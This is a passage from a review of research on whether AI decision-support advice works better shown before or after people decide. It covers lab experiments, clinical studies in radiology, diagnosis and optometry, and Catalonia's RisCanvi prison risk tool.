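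Results differ on other tasks. Kokje and colleagues cite a 2024 object-classification experiment by Papenkordt in which people who asked for explanations relied on the AI more. This reduced underreliance but not overreliance. Those explanations included written reasons, whereas the similarity score was a single number.

#### Advice only after a disagreement

The third experiment tested a form of AI-after in which participants answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs, so most of the advice never appeared. Participants who saw a contradicting answer could then change their own. Each of 86 people judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 with AI-before and 40 with this form of AI-after. They knew the rule, so they could infer that the AI agreed with them when nothing appeared.

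Final accuracy was 93.2% with this arrangement and, based on the paper's breakdown of decisions, 92.3% with AI-before. The difference was not significant. Both arrangements did better than having no AI, but neither did much better than the AI alone.

Participants who answered first were fairly good at deciding when to change their minds. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched 59% of the time if it was right and 16% of the time if it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from about 88% on first answers to 93%. They corrected far more mistakes than they introduced, mainly because the AI was usually right when they disagreed.

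But answering first led to better use of right advice and more final answers that matched the AI's mistakes, the opposite of what supporters of this order would expect. When the AI was right, participants ended with the wrong answer in 4.3% of cases if they had answered first and 6.0% if they had seen the advice first. When the AI was wrong, they ended with the wrong answer in 38% and 28% of cases, respectively.

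The main reason is that participants and the AI independently made the same mistake in 26% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Participants then saw no advice and had no chance to reconsider. In the other 74%, they first answered correctly but sometimes switched to the AI's answer, which accounted for another 12% of all the cases where the AI was wrong. The shared mistakes would not count as overreliance under the narrower definition, since the advice had no effect on them.

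Kokje and colleagues conclude from all three experiments that delaying advice may reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. For the third experiment, this conclusion depends on counting only the cases in which advice appeared. Participants accepted a smaller share of that advice than they did with AI-before, but they saw it only when they had disagreed with the AI, and anyone would accept less advice in such cases. Across all the pairs, the answer-first arrangement had less underreliance than AI-before.

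In each arrangement, each person saw only three pairs on which the AI was wrong, so the figures for wrong advice are less certain than those for right advice. They still show a weakness of presenting only disagreements, which saves people from reopening cases they got right but can't alert them to mistakes they share with the AI.

Participants also rated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 7. They were more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they made a mistake. When they correctly accepted the AI's answer, they were no more confident than when they made a mistake. Someone who has already committed to an answer may accept a correction without being convinced by it. The researchers did not ask about confidence under AI-before, so this pattern may not be specific to answering first.

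### When seeing the advice first helped

In a master's thesis at the University of Georgia, *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice*, Joaquin (2023) found a clear advantage for showing AI advice before people decide. The thesis is about conservatism bias, the tendency to change one's beliefs too little in response to new evidence. An investor with this bias might read a very good earnings report and raise her opinion of the company only slightly.

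In the experiment, 183 online workers estimated start-up companies' chances of success. They saw ratings of each company's leadership, technology, market and competitors, and a formula turned these ratings into the true probability. The workers practised on 18 companies, with feedback, and then judged nine more, which provided the main results. As expected, those without AI gave estimates that were too high for weak companies and too low for strong ones.

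The AI's advice was always the true probability, although the instructions described it as 80% accurate. The average error was 20.7 percentage points without AI, 18.6 when people saw the advice after making their own estimate, and 12.7 when they saw it before. The difference between the two orders was significant, but showing the advice after an estimate was not clearly better than showing none. People who had already given an estimate seem to have moved too little towards the AI's more accurate one.

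This is good evidence that people underrely on AI advice after answering first, but weak evidence about which order is better in practice. The AI was never wrong, so participants could not overrely on it. The thesis also measured accuracy as distance from the advice, so following the advice more closely automatically counted as more accurate. If the AI had been badly wrong about some companies, following it more closely would have made those estimates worse.

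The quality of the adviser may also explain why older experiments with human advice had different results. In Sniezek and Buckley's 1995 experiment, as Joaquin describes it, people answered two-option questions about business news, such as whether Americans spent 41% of their food money in supermarkets or restaurants. Those who answered before seeing the advice had the highest final accuracy. But the advisers were other participants, assigned to the role at random, so they knew no more than the people they advised, and following them more closely had little benefit.

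Early advice also helped teams in *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD. The laboratory experiment varied whether and when teams received an algorithm's advice on a prediction task. Teams that received the advice earlier made better decisions because they adopted it more readily. But they also put less effort into working out together what the problem involved and which factors predicted the outcome. A team that skips this work has less to check the advice against if the algorithm starts to fail.

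What people know about the AI's accuracy could change all of these results. Agudo's participants received no accuracy rate, Kokje's knew only that mistakes were possible, and Joaquin's received a figure that was too low. Suffel's *Anchor-In-The-Loop* proposes a laboratory experiment in which participants would make forecasts in an aviation-inspired task, seeing the AI's advice before or after giving their own answer, with or without a warning about its accuracy. The paper has no results yet.

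### Results by order

Each pair of figures below gives AI-before first and AI-after second. The two figures in a pair are comparable, but figures from different experiments usually are not, because the experiments measured different things. "Overreliance" here means ending with the AI's answer when it was wrong, even if the person made the same mistake alone. For Swaroop's experiments, it also includes accepting an inferior medicine. A dash means the paper gives no comparable figure.

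| Experiment | AI's accuracy | Final accuracy | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agudo and colleagues, experiment 1 | 67% | 34.2% / 43.2% (only the case with wrong advice) | 20% / 14% | – |
| Agudo and colleagues, experiment 2 | 67% | 29.5% / 31.3% (right on all three cases with wrong advice) | 24% / 21% (at least once) | – |
| Swaroop and colleagues, experiment 1, no timer | Score of 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.75 | 51% / 37% | – |
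| Swaroop and colleagues, experiment 1, timer | Score of 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.75 | 56% / 42% | – |
| Swaroop and colleagues, experiment 2, no timer | Score of 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.79 | 41% / 36% | – |
| Swaroop and colleagues, experiment 2, timer | Score of 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.76 | 59% / 44% | – |
| Kokje and colleagues, advice only after a disagreement | 92.5% | 92.3% / 93.2% | 28% / 38% | 6.0% / 4.3% |
| Joaquin | 100% | Average error of 12.7 / 18.6 points | Not possible | – |

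## What do experiments with clinicians show?

Few experiments have compared showing clinicians the same AI advice before and after they make an initial decision. In the two that used a separate group for each order, overall accuracy was about the same. In a third, radiologists did better when they saw the advice first, but they had all read the same cases a few weeks earlier with the advice shown second. Most other experiments compare clinicians who have AI advice with clinicians who don't. They show how much good advice helps and how much bad advice hurts, but not when a tool should show it.

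### Diagnosing written cases with a language model

Everett and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons between December 2024 and January 2025. The participants were 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, 39 of them still in training. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the doctor proposed three diagnoses, gave evidence for and against each, and chose a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Other doctors marked the answers out of 19 without knowing which group each answer came from.

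The 27 doctors in the AI-before group pasted the case into the customised GPT-4 and could read its analysis before writing their answers. The 43 in the AI-after group answered first, using resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then gave the AI the case and their answers, read its analysis, and kept or revised their answers.

Doctors who saw the AI advice before making a decision scored 85% on average, and those who saw it afterwards scored 82%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 percentage points in favour of showing the advice afterwards to 8 in favour of showing it before. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

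The AI-before group had a clearer lead on the final diagnosis and next steps, scoring 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The two groups scored almost the same on the evidence for and against each diagnosis. The final diagnosis and next steps carry only 4 of the 19 marks, so this lead adds less than 2 percentage points to the overall score, though patients would probably care more about those 4 marks than the other 15. This was one of several secondary results in a trial that the researchers call exploratory, so it needs confirming.

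Both groups did better than the 75% that the paper gives for doctors using conventional resources alone. That figure comes from the AI-after group's first answers, because no separate group worked without AI. The AI-after comparison therefore uses two answers from the same doctor on the same case, so differences in skill between doctors don't affect it. But some of that group's improvement may come from taking a second look, or from doctors having tried less hard the first time.

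The paper's abstract gives the AI's score when working alone as 90%, but the results section gives 87%. The abstract may have rounded the median of 89.5% mentioned in the discussion, while the results give the mean. Both figures are based on only 30 AI answers, five for each case. Neither group of doctors scored higher than the AI.

Seeing the AI's analysis sometimes made a doctor's answer worse. In the AI-after group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). The falls were small, totalling 13 marks against 102 gained, but answering first doesn't fully protect a doctor from bad advice. There is no comparable figure for AI-before, so the 8% doesn't show that AI-after is riskier.

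Doctors spent an average of 631 seconds per case with AI-before and 688 with AI-after, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then excluded the six doctors who had not always followed the procedure, all of them from the AI-after group. That group's average rose to 723 seconds, and the difference became statistically significant. If those six tended to work quickly, removing them made the group look slower than it was.

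#### The AI's answer also depended on the order

Changing the order in this trial also changed what information the AI had. In the AI-after condition, the AI received the doctor's answers before making its suggestions, and it tended to repeat the doctor's diagnoses and next steps. Its suggestions included all of the doctor's next steps 52% of the time when it had received them, and 24% of the time when it had not.

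Advice that repeats the doctor's answers does the most harm when the doctor is wrong and most needs a different view. Some of the benefit of showing AI advice first may therefore come from better advice rather than from doctors making better use of it. A developer could prevent this repetition by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answers. Nobody has tested whether showing the advice first would still produce better final diagnoses and next steps with that change.

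The groups differed in other ways too. The system was supposed to show the AI-after group a table comparing the AI's reasoning with the doctor's, but it omitted the table in 10% of cases. The researchers also assigned whole sessions of up to five doctors to the same order, which makes it harder to balance the groups. In the AI-after group, 42% of doctors used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 33% in the other group.

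### Reading X-rays of dogs

The doctors in that trial often changed their answers after seeing the AI's, but in the Mars study by Fogliato and colleagues, the eight veterinary radiologists who saw the AI's advice after answering revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers. They still came close to the 11 radiologists who saw the advice before answering, both in agreement with the AI (89% against 91%) and in accuracy (90% against 91%).

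The kind of advice may explain part of this difference. GPT-4 gave the doctors written reasons and critiques of their diagnoses, while the Mars radiologists saw only percentages and red triangles. A doctor who has proposed three diagnoses also has more room to revise her answer than a radiologist who has marked a finding absent.

Fogliato and colleagues expected answering first to slow the radiologists down considerably. The median time per image was 152 seconds when radiologists saw the AI's advice before answering and 139 seconds when they answered first. The mean times were 189 and 191 seconds, respectively. The fastest radiologist took just over a minute per image and the slowest more than six, so a study of this size could easily miss a real difference. Those who answered first also spent little time on the AI's output, which would have kept the second step short.

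Radiologists who saw the AI's advice before deciding found it useful for 36% of images, compared with 17% for those who saw it after. The gap was less than 10 percentage points over the first five images and as large as 30 points over the last five, so a short trial might miss how much users come to dislike a tool. On a scale from 1 to 7, the group that saw the advice first also rated the AI higher for accuracy (4.4 vs. 3.1), confidence (4.3 vs. 3.0) and speed (4.2 vs. 2.5).

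The study's main weakness is its sample of only 19 radiologists. They gave more than 25,000 answers, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so one unusually trusting radiologist in a group of eight could shift the result. Before analysing the data, the researchers estimated that they had about a 60% chance of detecting the difference in agreement they were looking for. They found one (p = 0.04), but they used a one-sided test with a significance threshold of 0.1, which is looser than usual.

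The small rise in agreement with the AI is therefore plausible but not certain. The radiologists also saw a single image without the animal's history and knew their answers would not affect its treatment.

Showing the advice first also seems to have made the radiologists agree with each other more. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the AI-before group scored 0.55 and the AI-after group 0.49. A hospital might welcome more consistent diagnoses, but if radiologists agree because they all followed the same AI, a colleague's second opinion is less likely to catch a mistake.

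### Detection and diagnosis

The strongest result in favour of showing AI advice first comes from breast ultrasound. *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues, 2018) tested a program that rates how likely a breast lump is to be cancer. Three radiologists judged 500 cases alone, then again immediately after seeing the AI's rating. Four weeks later, they judged 450 of the same cases with the rating on the screen from the start.

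The table shows the chance that a radiologist would rate a randomly chosen malignant lump as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the AI alone scored 0.865.

| Radiologist's experience | No AI | AI-after | AI-before |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 years | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.821 |
| More than 10 years | 0.754 | 0.767 | 0.831 |
| More than 5 years | 0.733 | 0.786 | 0.799 |

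The average gain over working alone was about twice as large with AI-before as with AI-after. The individual gains were statistically significant for all three radiologists with AI-before and for none with AI-after, although one came close.

The design favoured showing the AI's advice before the radiologists decided, though, because that condition always came last, when they had already seen the cases and become used to the AI. The researchers also compared each order with no AI rather than with the other order. Some of them worked for a company, Koios Medical. The AI was also much better than the radiologists, so anything that made them follow it more closely would probably have raised their scores.

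Barinov and colleagues note that earlier studies found little difference between the two orders, and suggest this is because those studies tested detection programs. In detection, the radiologist looks for suspicious areas and the AI adds some of its own, so the final list is roughly the same whichever set comes first. In diagnosis, both judge the same lump, so the radiologist has to give up her own opinion to accept a different one, which is harder once she has recorded it.

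A study of lung scans by Hsu and colleagues fits this explanation. It was the only one of 11 studies in a review of AI for lung cancer screening, *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection* (Geppert, Asgharzadeh and colleagues, 2024), that tested both concurrent and second reading. Six radiologists read 150 CT scans. They found 79% of the nodules with concurrent reading and 80% with second reading, and correctly cleared 81% and 82% of people without nodules. Here too, the radiologists did the concurrent reading last, so practice should have improved those results, but they were no better.

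*The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance* (Li, Pehrson and colleagues, 2021), a larger review, covered 38 studies of chest images, 19 with concurrent reading and 20 with second reading. It cannot settle the question because only one study, by Beyer and colleagues, tested both. In that study, according to the review, concurrent reading raised the share of nodules found from 56.6% to 61.6% and took 43 seconds longer than reading alone, while second reading lowered the share from 56.5% to 52.9% and saved 20 seconds.

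The labels on these results appear to be swapped, since second reading should take longer than reading alone. If so, second reading found more nodules but took more time, which is the trade-off Gleeson and colleagues describe.

### More cancers found, more false alarms

Geppert and colleagues reviewed screening studies that compared concurrent reading, in which radiologists have the AI's marks from the start, with reading without AI. Radiologists with concurrent AI found more of the nodules that needed action, by 5 to 20 percentage points. They also raised more false alarms, so the share of people without such nodules whom they correctly cleared fell by 3 to 7 points.

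The reviewers estimated what this might mean for a million people, of whom 0.5% have lung cancer. With the AI, radiologists would find 150 to 750 more cancers, but they would also send 59,700 to 79,600 more people without cancer for further scans or tests. The ends of these ranges seem to come from two different studies. Based on one study, radiologists would send about 80 more people without cancer for follow-up for each extra cancer found. Based on the other, they would send about 530.

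All 11 studies in the review had a high risk of bias, and the reviewers call the million-person example hypothetical. The example doesn't show that radiologists relied on the AI too much, because a program set to mark anything faintly suspicious would produce the same pattern even if they considered every mark carefully. Second reading might not avoid the false alarms, since readers in the study by Hsu's group cleared almost the same share of people with it as with concurrent reading.

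The averages in the review by Li and colleagues are more favourable. With AI, doctors found 74.6% of abnormalities, up from 67.8% without it, and correctly cleared 85.4% of normal cases, up from 82.2%. But the review combined many diseases, both kinds of reading, and chest X-rays as well as CT scans. Despite its weaknesses, the narrower review is a better guide for a programme that screens healthy people for lung cancer.

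### Trials of language models without a second order

Most trials of language models also compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't, and their results vary. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes one randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, and a later one that found a modest improvement on patient care tasks. In a more recent trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 53 participants worked on kidney cases with AI and 44 without it. Comparing groups with and without AI doesn't show whether it matters if doctors see the advice before or after making their own decision.

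Everett and colleagues compare their trial with one published in 2024 by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, which used the same cases and marking scheme. In the earlier trial, doctors used an ordinary language model and did not improve significantly, although the AI alone had a median score of 92%. Everett and colleagues credit their customised system for their better results.

That may be right, but more of the doctors in the later trial had also used generative AI before. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Doctors who know how to prompt a language model may get more from it whether they see its advice before or after making their own decision.

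### When the advice is wrong

In several studies, researchers knowingly gave clinicians wrong advice. The results show how far such advice can mislead experts. But the studies did not vary whether clinicians saw the advice before or after giving their own answer, so they cannot show whether answering first would have helped.

The best-known recent example is a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

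| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were almost 37 percentage points less accurate when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right. These figures don't show how the same radiologists would have done alone. Some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder. The suggestions didn't come from a real AI, so the mistakes in them may have been ones that a real AI would rarely make.

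Other studies found the same pattern with different tools. In 2003, Tsai and colleagues reported that doctors agreed with wrong computer readings of electrocardiograms more often when they were shown those readings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. According to the same article, correct advice made accurate decisions ten times as likely. That figure probably refers to the odds, because a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less.

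#### Extra detail that misled

*Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs* (Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues, 2024) tested 30 optometrists at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Each diagnosed 30 patients from retinal scans, ten without AI, ten with the AI's diagnosis, and ten with its diagnosis and a coloured overlay marking the features it had detected in the scan. The researchers deliberately chose many cases in which the AI's real output was wrong or ambiguous, although such cases are rare with this system.

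The optometrists agreed with the reference diagnosis in 81% of cases without AI, 75% with the AI's diagnosis, and 68% when they also had the overlay. The drop from 81% to 75% is uncertain because it was barely significant, and not significant when the researchers left out three cases of one eye condition. The optometrists also saw different patients in each format. The researchers matched the patients for diagnosis and difficulty, but one unusually hard case in a set of ten could still affect the result.

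When the AI was wrong, the optometrists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 58 of 90 answers without the overlay and 53 of 90 with it. The overlay reduced accuracy mainly when the AI's diagnosis was right. The optometrists then agreed with the reference diagnosis in 95% of answers without the overlay and 83% with it.

For example, the AI correctly called one patient's eye normal, but the overlay coloured small areas as a membrane on the retina. Seven of the 30 optometrists diagnosed a membrane. In a very similar case without the overlay, 29 of 30 agreed that the eye was normal.

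These optometrists followed the AI's coloured overlay rather than its conclusion when the two conflicted. With the overlay, they reported more trust in the AI but were less accurate. An optometrist who had already written "normal" might have ignored the coloured areas, but the study did not test this because Carmichael and colleagues showed all of the AI's output from the start.

### Correcting an AI and correcting a colleague

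A clinician who sees AI advice before deciding may follow it because it comes from an AI, or because any opinion she sees first would influence her. The breast-screening study *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* helps separate these explanations. The second readers saw marks that came from an AI in about half of the cases and from a radiologist in the rest. The researchers told them the source only half of the time.

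The second readers' final decisions were correct for 80.8% of breasts when the first reader was an AI and 85.0% when it was a radiologist. The difference arose mainly because the AI's own readings were less accurate, with 74.0% correct against 84.5% for the radiologists. The researchers had set the AI to find as many cancers as the radiologists did, and at that setting it raised many false alarms. The second readers improved on the AI's accuracy by almost 7 points and on the radiologists' by half a point. The abstract gives 80.8% as the AI's own accuracy, but the results make clear that this figure is for the final decisions.

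They also seem to have been more sceptical of the AI. Among equally accurate first readings, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had made the reading. Second readers corrected 19.1% of mistakes when they knew who had made the marks and 13.6% when they didn't. Before the study, they had all read a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, which may have taught them what to look for.

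This is some evidence that clinicians who know an AI's weaknesses do not necessarily defer to it when they see its opinion first. But their scepticism also led them to miss cancers. In 13 readings, a second reader dismissed a cancer that the first reader had marked, and all of those marks came from the AI.

In the same study, second readers corrected false alarms more often than missed cancers. Counting both kinds of first reader, they removed 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed (38%). With a false alarm, the reader knows where to look, but to find a missed cancer she has to search the rest of the image. These results may be better than they would be in ordinary screening, because 85 of the 220 women had cancer and the readers may have been unusually alert.

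### Deciding before the advice appears

In an emergency, clinicians may decide before the AI has enough information to recommend anything. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation with 35 doctors and other clinicians who treat injured patients. The participants listened to spoken reports about 12 imaginary children and decided, among other things, whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They could answer during the report, which lasted about 90 seconds, or in the 30 seconds after it.

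For six of the children, a simulated AI gave its recommendations at the end of the report. Clinicians could answer before seeing them but didn't have to, so the design was neither AI-before nor strictly AI-after. In 134 of 408 decisions, they answered and moved on to the next child before the recommendation appeared. In many of the others, they had already chosen an answer and kept it.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the AI's summary and recommendations as with no AI. That would raise a 55% chance of being right to about 69%. A summary without recommendations was not clearly better than no AI.

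The recommendations probably don't explain all of the improvement, though. Among final answers that clinicians had chosen before any recommendation could appear, 64% were right in this condition, compared with 56% without AI. This comparison is slightly biased because it leaves out early mistakes that clinicians later corrected. But few clinicians changed their answers at that stage, so the bias can explain only part of the difference.

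A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong, but they did little visible harm. Only two answers changed from right to wrong after a wrong recommendation. In another six cases, clinicians who had not yet answered chose the wrong option after seeing a wrong recommendation. Most participants had already answered before the recommendation appeared, which seems to have limited both the harm from bad advice and the benefit from good advice. Mastrianni and colleagues note that some participants found conflicting recommendations useful because they made them stop and think, while 12 ignored all the recommendations.

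### Does experience protect against wrong advice?

In the mammography study, experience made a large difference when the AI's suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was right. This makes sense if experts are better than beginners at recognising bad suggestions but no better at accepting good ones. The article on the study of 223 health professionals also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often.

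The optometrists are an exception. Those with more experience were more confident and trusted the AI less, but they were no more accurate. All the optometrists worked at a specialist eye hospital, so the less experienced group may have known enough to do equally well. Half of the cases were ambiguous even to a consultant, and more experience may not help with those.

Good advice tends to help beginners more than experts, because beginners make more mistakes that it can correct. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a list of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. When the model's output was biased, the benefit shrank considerably.

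Studies of chest imaging are less consistent. In one reported by Li and colleagues, AI raised junior radiologists' scores from 0.76 to 0.96, on the same scale as the ultrasound results, while senior radiologists had no significant gain. In another, by Oda and colleagues, qualified radiologists improved and trainees did not. Oda's group suggested that the AI mostly prevented missed findings, whereas the trainees' mistakes were more often false alarms. So beginners may gain little if the AI doesn't correct the kind of mistake they make.

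None of the studies tested whether trainees should see AI advice after deciding and specialists before, though these results might suggest it because trainees have the most trouble rejecting wrong advice. Everett and colleagues included both trainees and senior doctors, and adjusting for experience did not change the comparison between the two orders, but the trial was too small to look for a different effect in each group. Having trainees answer first also has a drawback if the AI is a language model that sees their answer, because it may repeat that answer, which is more likely to be wrong than a specialist's.

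### Difficult cases

Advice has more effect on difficult cases, whether it helps or harms accuracy. On an easy case, the clinician would usually be right anyway, so neither the advice nor its timing can change much. The Mars results fit this, since timing affected agreement with the AI's flags only on findings where the researchers expected experts to disagree.

Language-model advice also seems to have helped most where doctors were doing badly. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, both orders mainly reduced the number of very low scores. In eight cases, doctors in the AI-after group went from none to all four of the marks for the final diagnosis and next steps after seeing the AI's analysis.

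In the trauma experiment, AI support multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.2 in borderline cases and by 1.8 overall. The researchers had the simulated AI make mistakes only in borderline cases, so that the mistakes would look realistic. Real systems are likely to make many of their mistakes in such cases too. If so, clinicians would have the most reason to accept advice where it is least reliable, and they could not tell this from the AI's average accuracy.

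## What has happened where such tools are in use?

An institution that adopts a decision-support tool usually shows all staff the advice at the same stage, either before or after they make an initial decision. Studies of routine use therefore tend to compare staff who have the tool with staff who don't, or describe how staff behave under that one arrangement. They can show how often people depart from the advice, and sometimes whether outcomes improve, but rarely how much either is due to when the advice appears.

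### Risk levels in Catalan prisons

RisCanvi, the tool Agudo's group simulated, has been in use since 2009. As of 2022 it affected the cases of about 7,700 people, according to an outside audit reported by Euronews (2024). Prison staff interview each inmate, in principle every six months, and rate a list of risk factors such as a history of violence or drug problems. The program returns a risk level for each of five outcomes: violent reoffending, reoffending in general, self-harm, violence inside the prison, and breaking the terms of leave.

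Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the algorithm, gives an example of how it calculates the risk of violence inside the prison. Being a convicted prisoner subtracts 3 points, a history of violence adds 3, and a lack of money adds 2. The total of 2 is below the threshold of 5, so the prisoner's risk is "low". Three of the five levels still come from sums like this, with weights that experts chose in 2010. The other two come from a statistical model fitted to past cases.

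About 100 of the 750 people who work with RisCanvi each day are "validators", according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. They decide whether the program's risk level fits the information their colleagues entered. A validator sees this level before recording her own, so this is AI-before. The case is unusual because the program calculates the level from the staff's own ratings. If they rate a prisoner badly on most factors, they and the program will probably both consider him dangerous. Staff who expect a level they disagree with could also rate the doubtful factors differently beforehand, and the records would then show them agreeing with the program.

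#### Where the 3.2% comes from

The best-known figure about RisCanvi is that professionals had contradicted the algorithm in only 3.2% of 89,638 uses since 2009, or about 2,900 times. Telos attributes the figure to a December 2021 report in the newspaper *La Vanguardia*, and Agudo and colleagues credit it to Saura and Aragó (2021), apparently the same article. An official in the Catalan justice department gave AlgorithmWatch a similar estimate, saying that the validators' level matches the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more".

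It is not clear which assessments the newspaper counted. Dribia's data contain almost 175,000 short and full assessments from 2010 to 2021, nearly twice the newspaper's count. The 3.2% figure also doesn't show whether officials raised or lowered the level, or whether they were right to.

Agudo and colleagues set the low rate of disagreement beside another figure: only 18% of the prisoners whom RisCanvi classified as high risk went on to reoffend. That makes the officials look far too trusting, but the 18% needs some unpacking. It comes from a study of an early version of the tool, and AlgorithmWatch's account suggests that it covers medium as well as high risk. In the same data, the tool had rated 77% of the later reoffenders as medium or high risk, and 57% of the other prisoners as low. Together, these figures imply that about 11% of the prisoners reoffended. For 1,000 prisoners, the results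 would look like this:

| RisCanvi's level | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Share who reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or high | 85 | 383 | 18% |
| Low | 25 | 507 | 5% |

An official who accepted every "low" rating would have been right for 95% of those prisoners. Accepting the other ratings is harder to judge, because "medium risk" isn't a prediction that someone will reoffend. Dribia found that most ratings are low, so a high overall rate of agreement could come mostly from officials sensibly accepting low ratings. To find out whether officials rely on the tool too much, researchers would need the rate of disagreement for each rating.

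#### Later evaluations

More recent figures show a different weakness. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) tested RisCanvi on 1,881 releases in 2019. Within five years, 29% of these people had returned to prison for a new offence. RisCanvi had missed 84.3% of them and wrongly flagged 5.2% of the others. Its accuracy was 71.5%, barely above the 71% from predicting that nobody would return.

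These rates imply that about 55% of the people the tool flagged returned to prison, three times the older figure of 18%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the early version did not yet predict reoffending in general and the newer evaluation seems to count only "high" as a flag. Still, the 18% figure poorly describes the tool that officials use now. If they defer to it too much, the likelier result is false reassurance about someone who will reoffend. Dribia found much the same pattern and explained that the thresholds keep false alarms low but lead to many missed cases.

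Even these error rates are uncertain, because the tool affects the outcomes it predicts. Dribia points out that a prisoner rated at high risk of self-harm may receive help that prevents it. The rating then looks like a false alarm, although it was useful.

Officials who doubt a level have little information for checking it. Dribia reports that the screen does not clearly show why the algorithm assigned the level, and recommends listing the factors that mattered most. According to Agudo and colleagues, the tool doesn't display its accuracy either.

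The level then influences a second decision, the judge's ruling on parole. The judge receives a report from the prison team, and according to Pascual (2021), part of it was produced by RisCanvi. The judge therefore also sees the advice before deciding, and by then prison staff have nearly always endorsed it. A judge could easily take this as two opinions in agreement, although the staff never recorded an opinion independent of the program.

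Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 7,302 prisoners were involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022. Of these, 5,785 had no valid assessment at the time, because staff had not done one or the last was more than six months old, so the order in which staff saw the advice made no difference for them.

### Why do officials agree more than participants in experiments?

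In some experiments on reoffending, participants who made their own predictions first changed few of them after seeing an algorithm's. Agudo and colleagues suggest that this order may partly explain why officials in Catalonia seem much more compliant. They may well be right, but much of the contrast comes from comparing two different measures.

The experiments usually report how often people switch to the AI's answer when they disagree with it, whereas the RisCanvi figure is the share of all cases in which the final level matches the program's. These measures can differ widely, as results from Berger and colleagues show. Across ten datasets, people's own answers conflicted with correct AI advice in 21% of cases and with wrong advice in 13%. In those conflicts, they adopted the correct advice 34% of the time and the wrong advice 20% of the time. Their final answers would therefore match the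 AI's in about 76% of all cases, mostly because they had agreed with it from the start, even though they switched in fewer than three in ten disagreements, which looks like strong resistance.

The order of advice and decision is therefore only one possible explanation for the gap between 76% and 97%. The RisCanvi officials work from ratings that also determine the program's answer, while participants in experiments form their views separately. The officials' screen has one button to validate the level and another to modify it, so agreeing takes less work. Officials may also fear blame. An official who lowers a "high" rating will have to explain herself if the prisoner then commits a serious crime, but if she accepts a "low" that turns out to be wrong, she can point to the tool.

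Professionals in this field do use advice that they see after giving their own answer. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, tested a machine-learning version of RisCanvi on several groups, including one of 25 professionals with expertise in criminology or the prison system. Each participant estimated the risk that a person would return to prison, then saw the algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. On the scale used in the breast ultrasound study, where guessing gives 0.5, the professionals improved from 0.64 to 0.77 when the algorithm showed a percentage, but only from 0.64 to 0.67 when it showed a score relative to other prisoners.

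How the tool expressed the risk may therefore have mattered a good deal, but the groups were small and the main test used only 11 cases. No group saw the advice before making their own judgement, so the study can't show whether doing so would have led these professionals to agree with it more. In discussions afterwards, professionals said they valued such a tool for training, consistency and checking difficult cases. Portela and colleagues recommend making the algorithm easy to override and want institutions to encourage staff to do so when appropriate.

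A prison service could measure the effect of order directly by randomly assigning half of its validators to choose a level before the program displays one. None of these evaluations did this.

### Child-welfare calls and pretrial hearings

Staff who see a score first do not always follow it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has used county records to score each report from 1 to 20. Workers see the score after taking the call and looking into the family's history, but before recording their decision. This counts as AI-before, although the workers already know much more about the case than a radiologist who opens an image with the AI's marks already on it.

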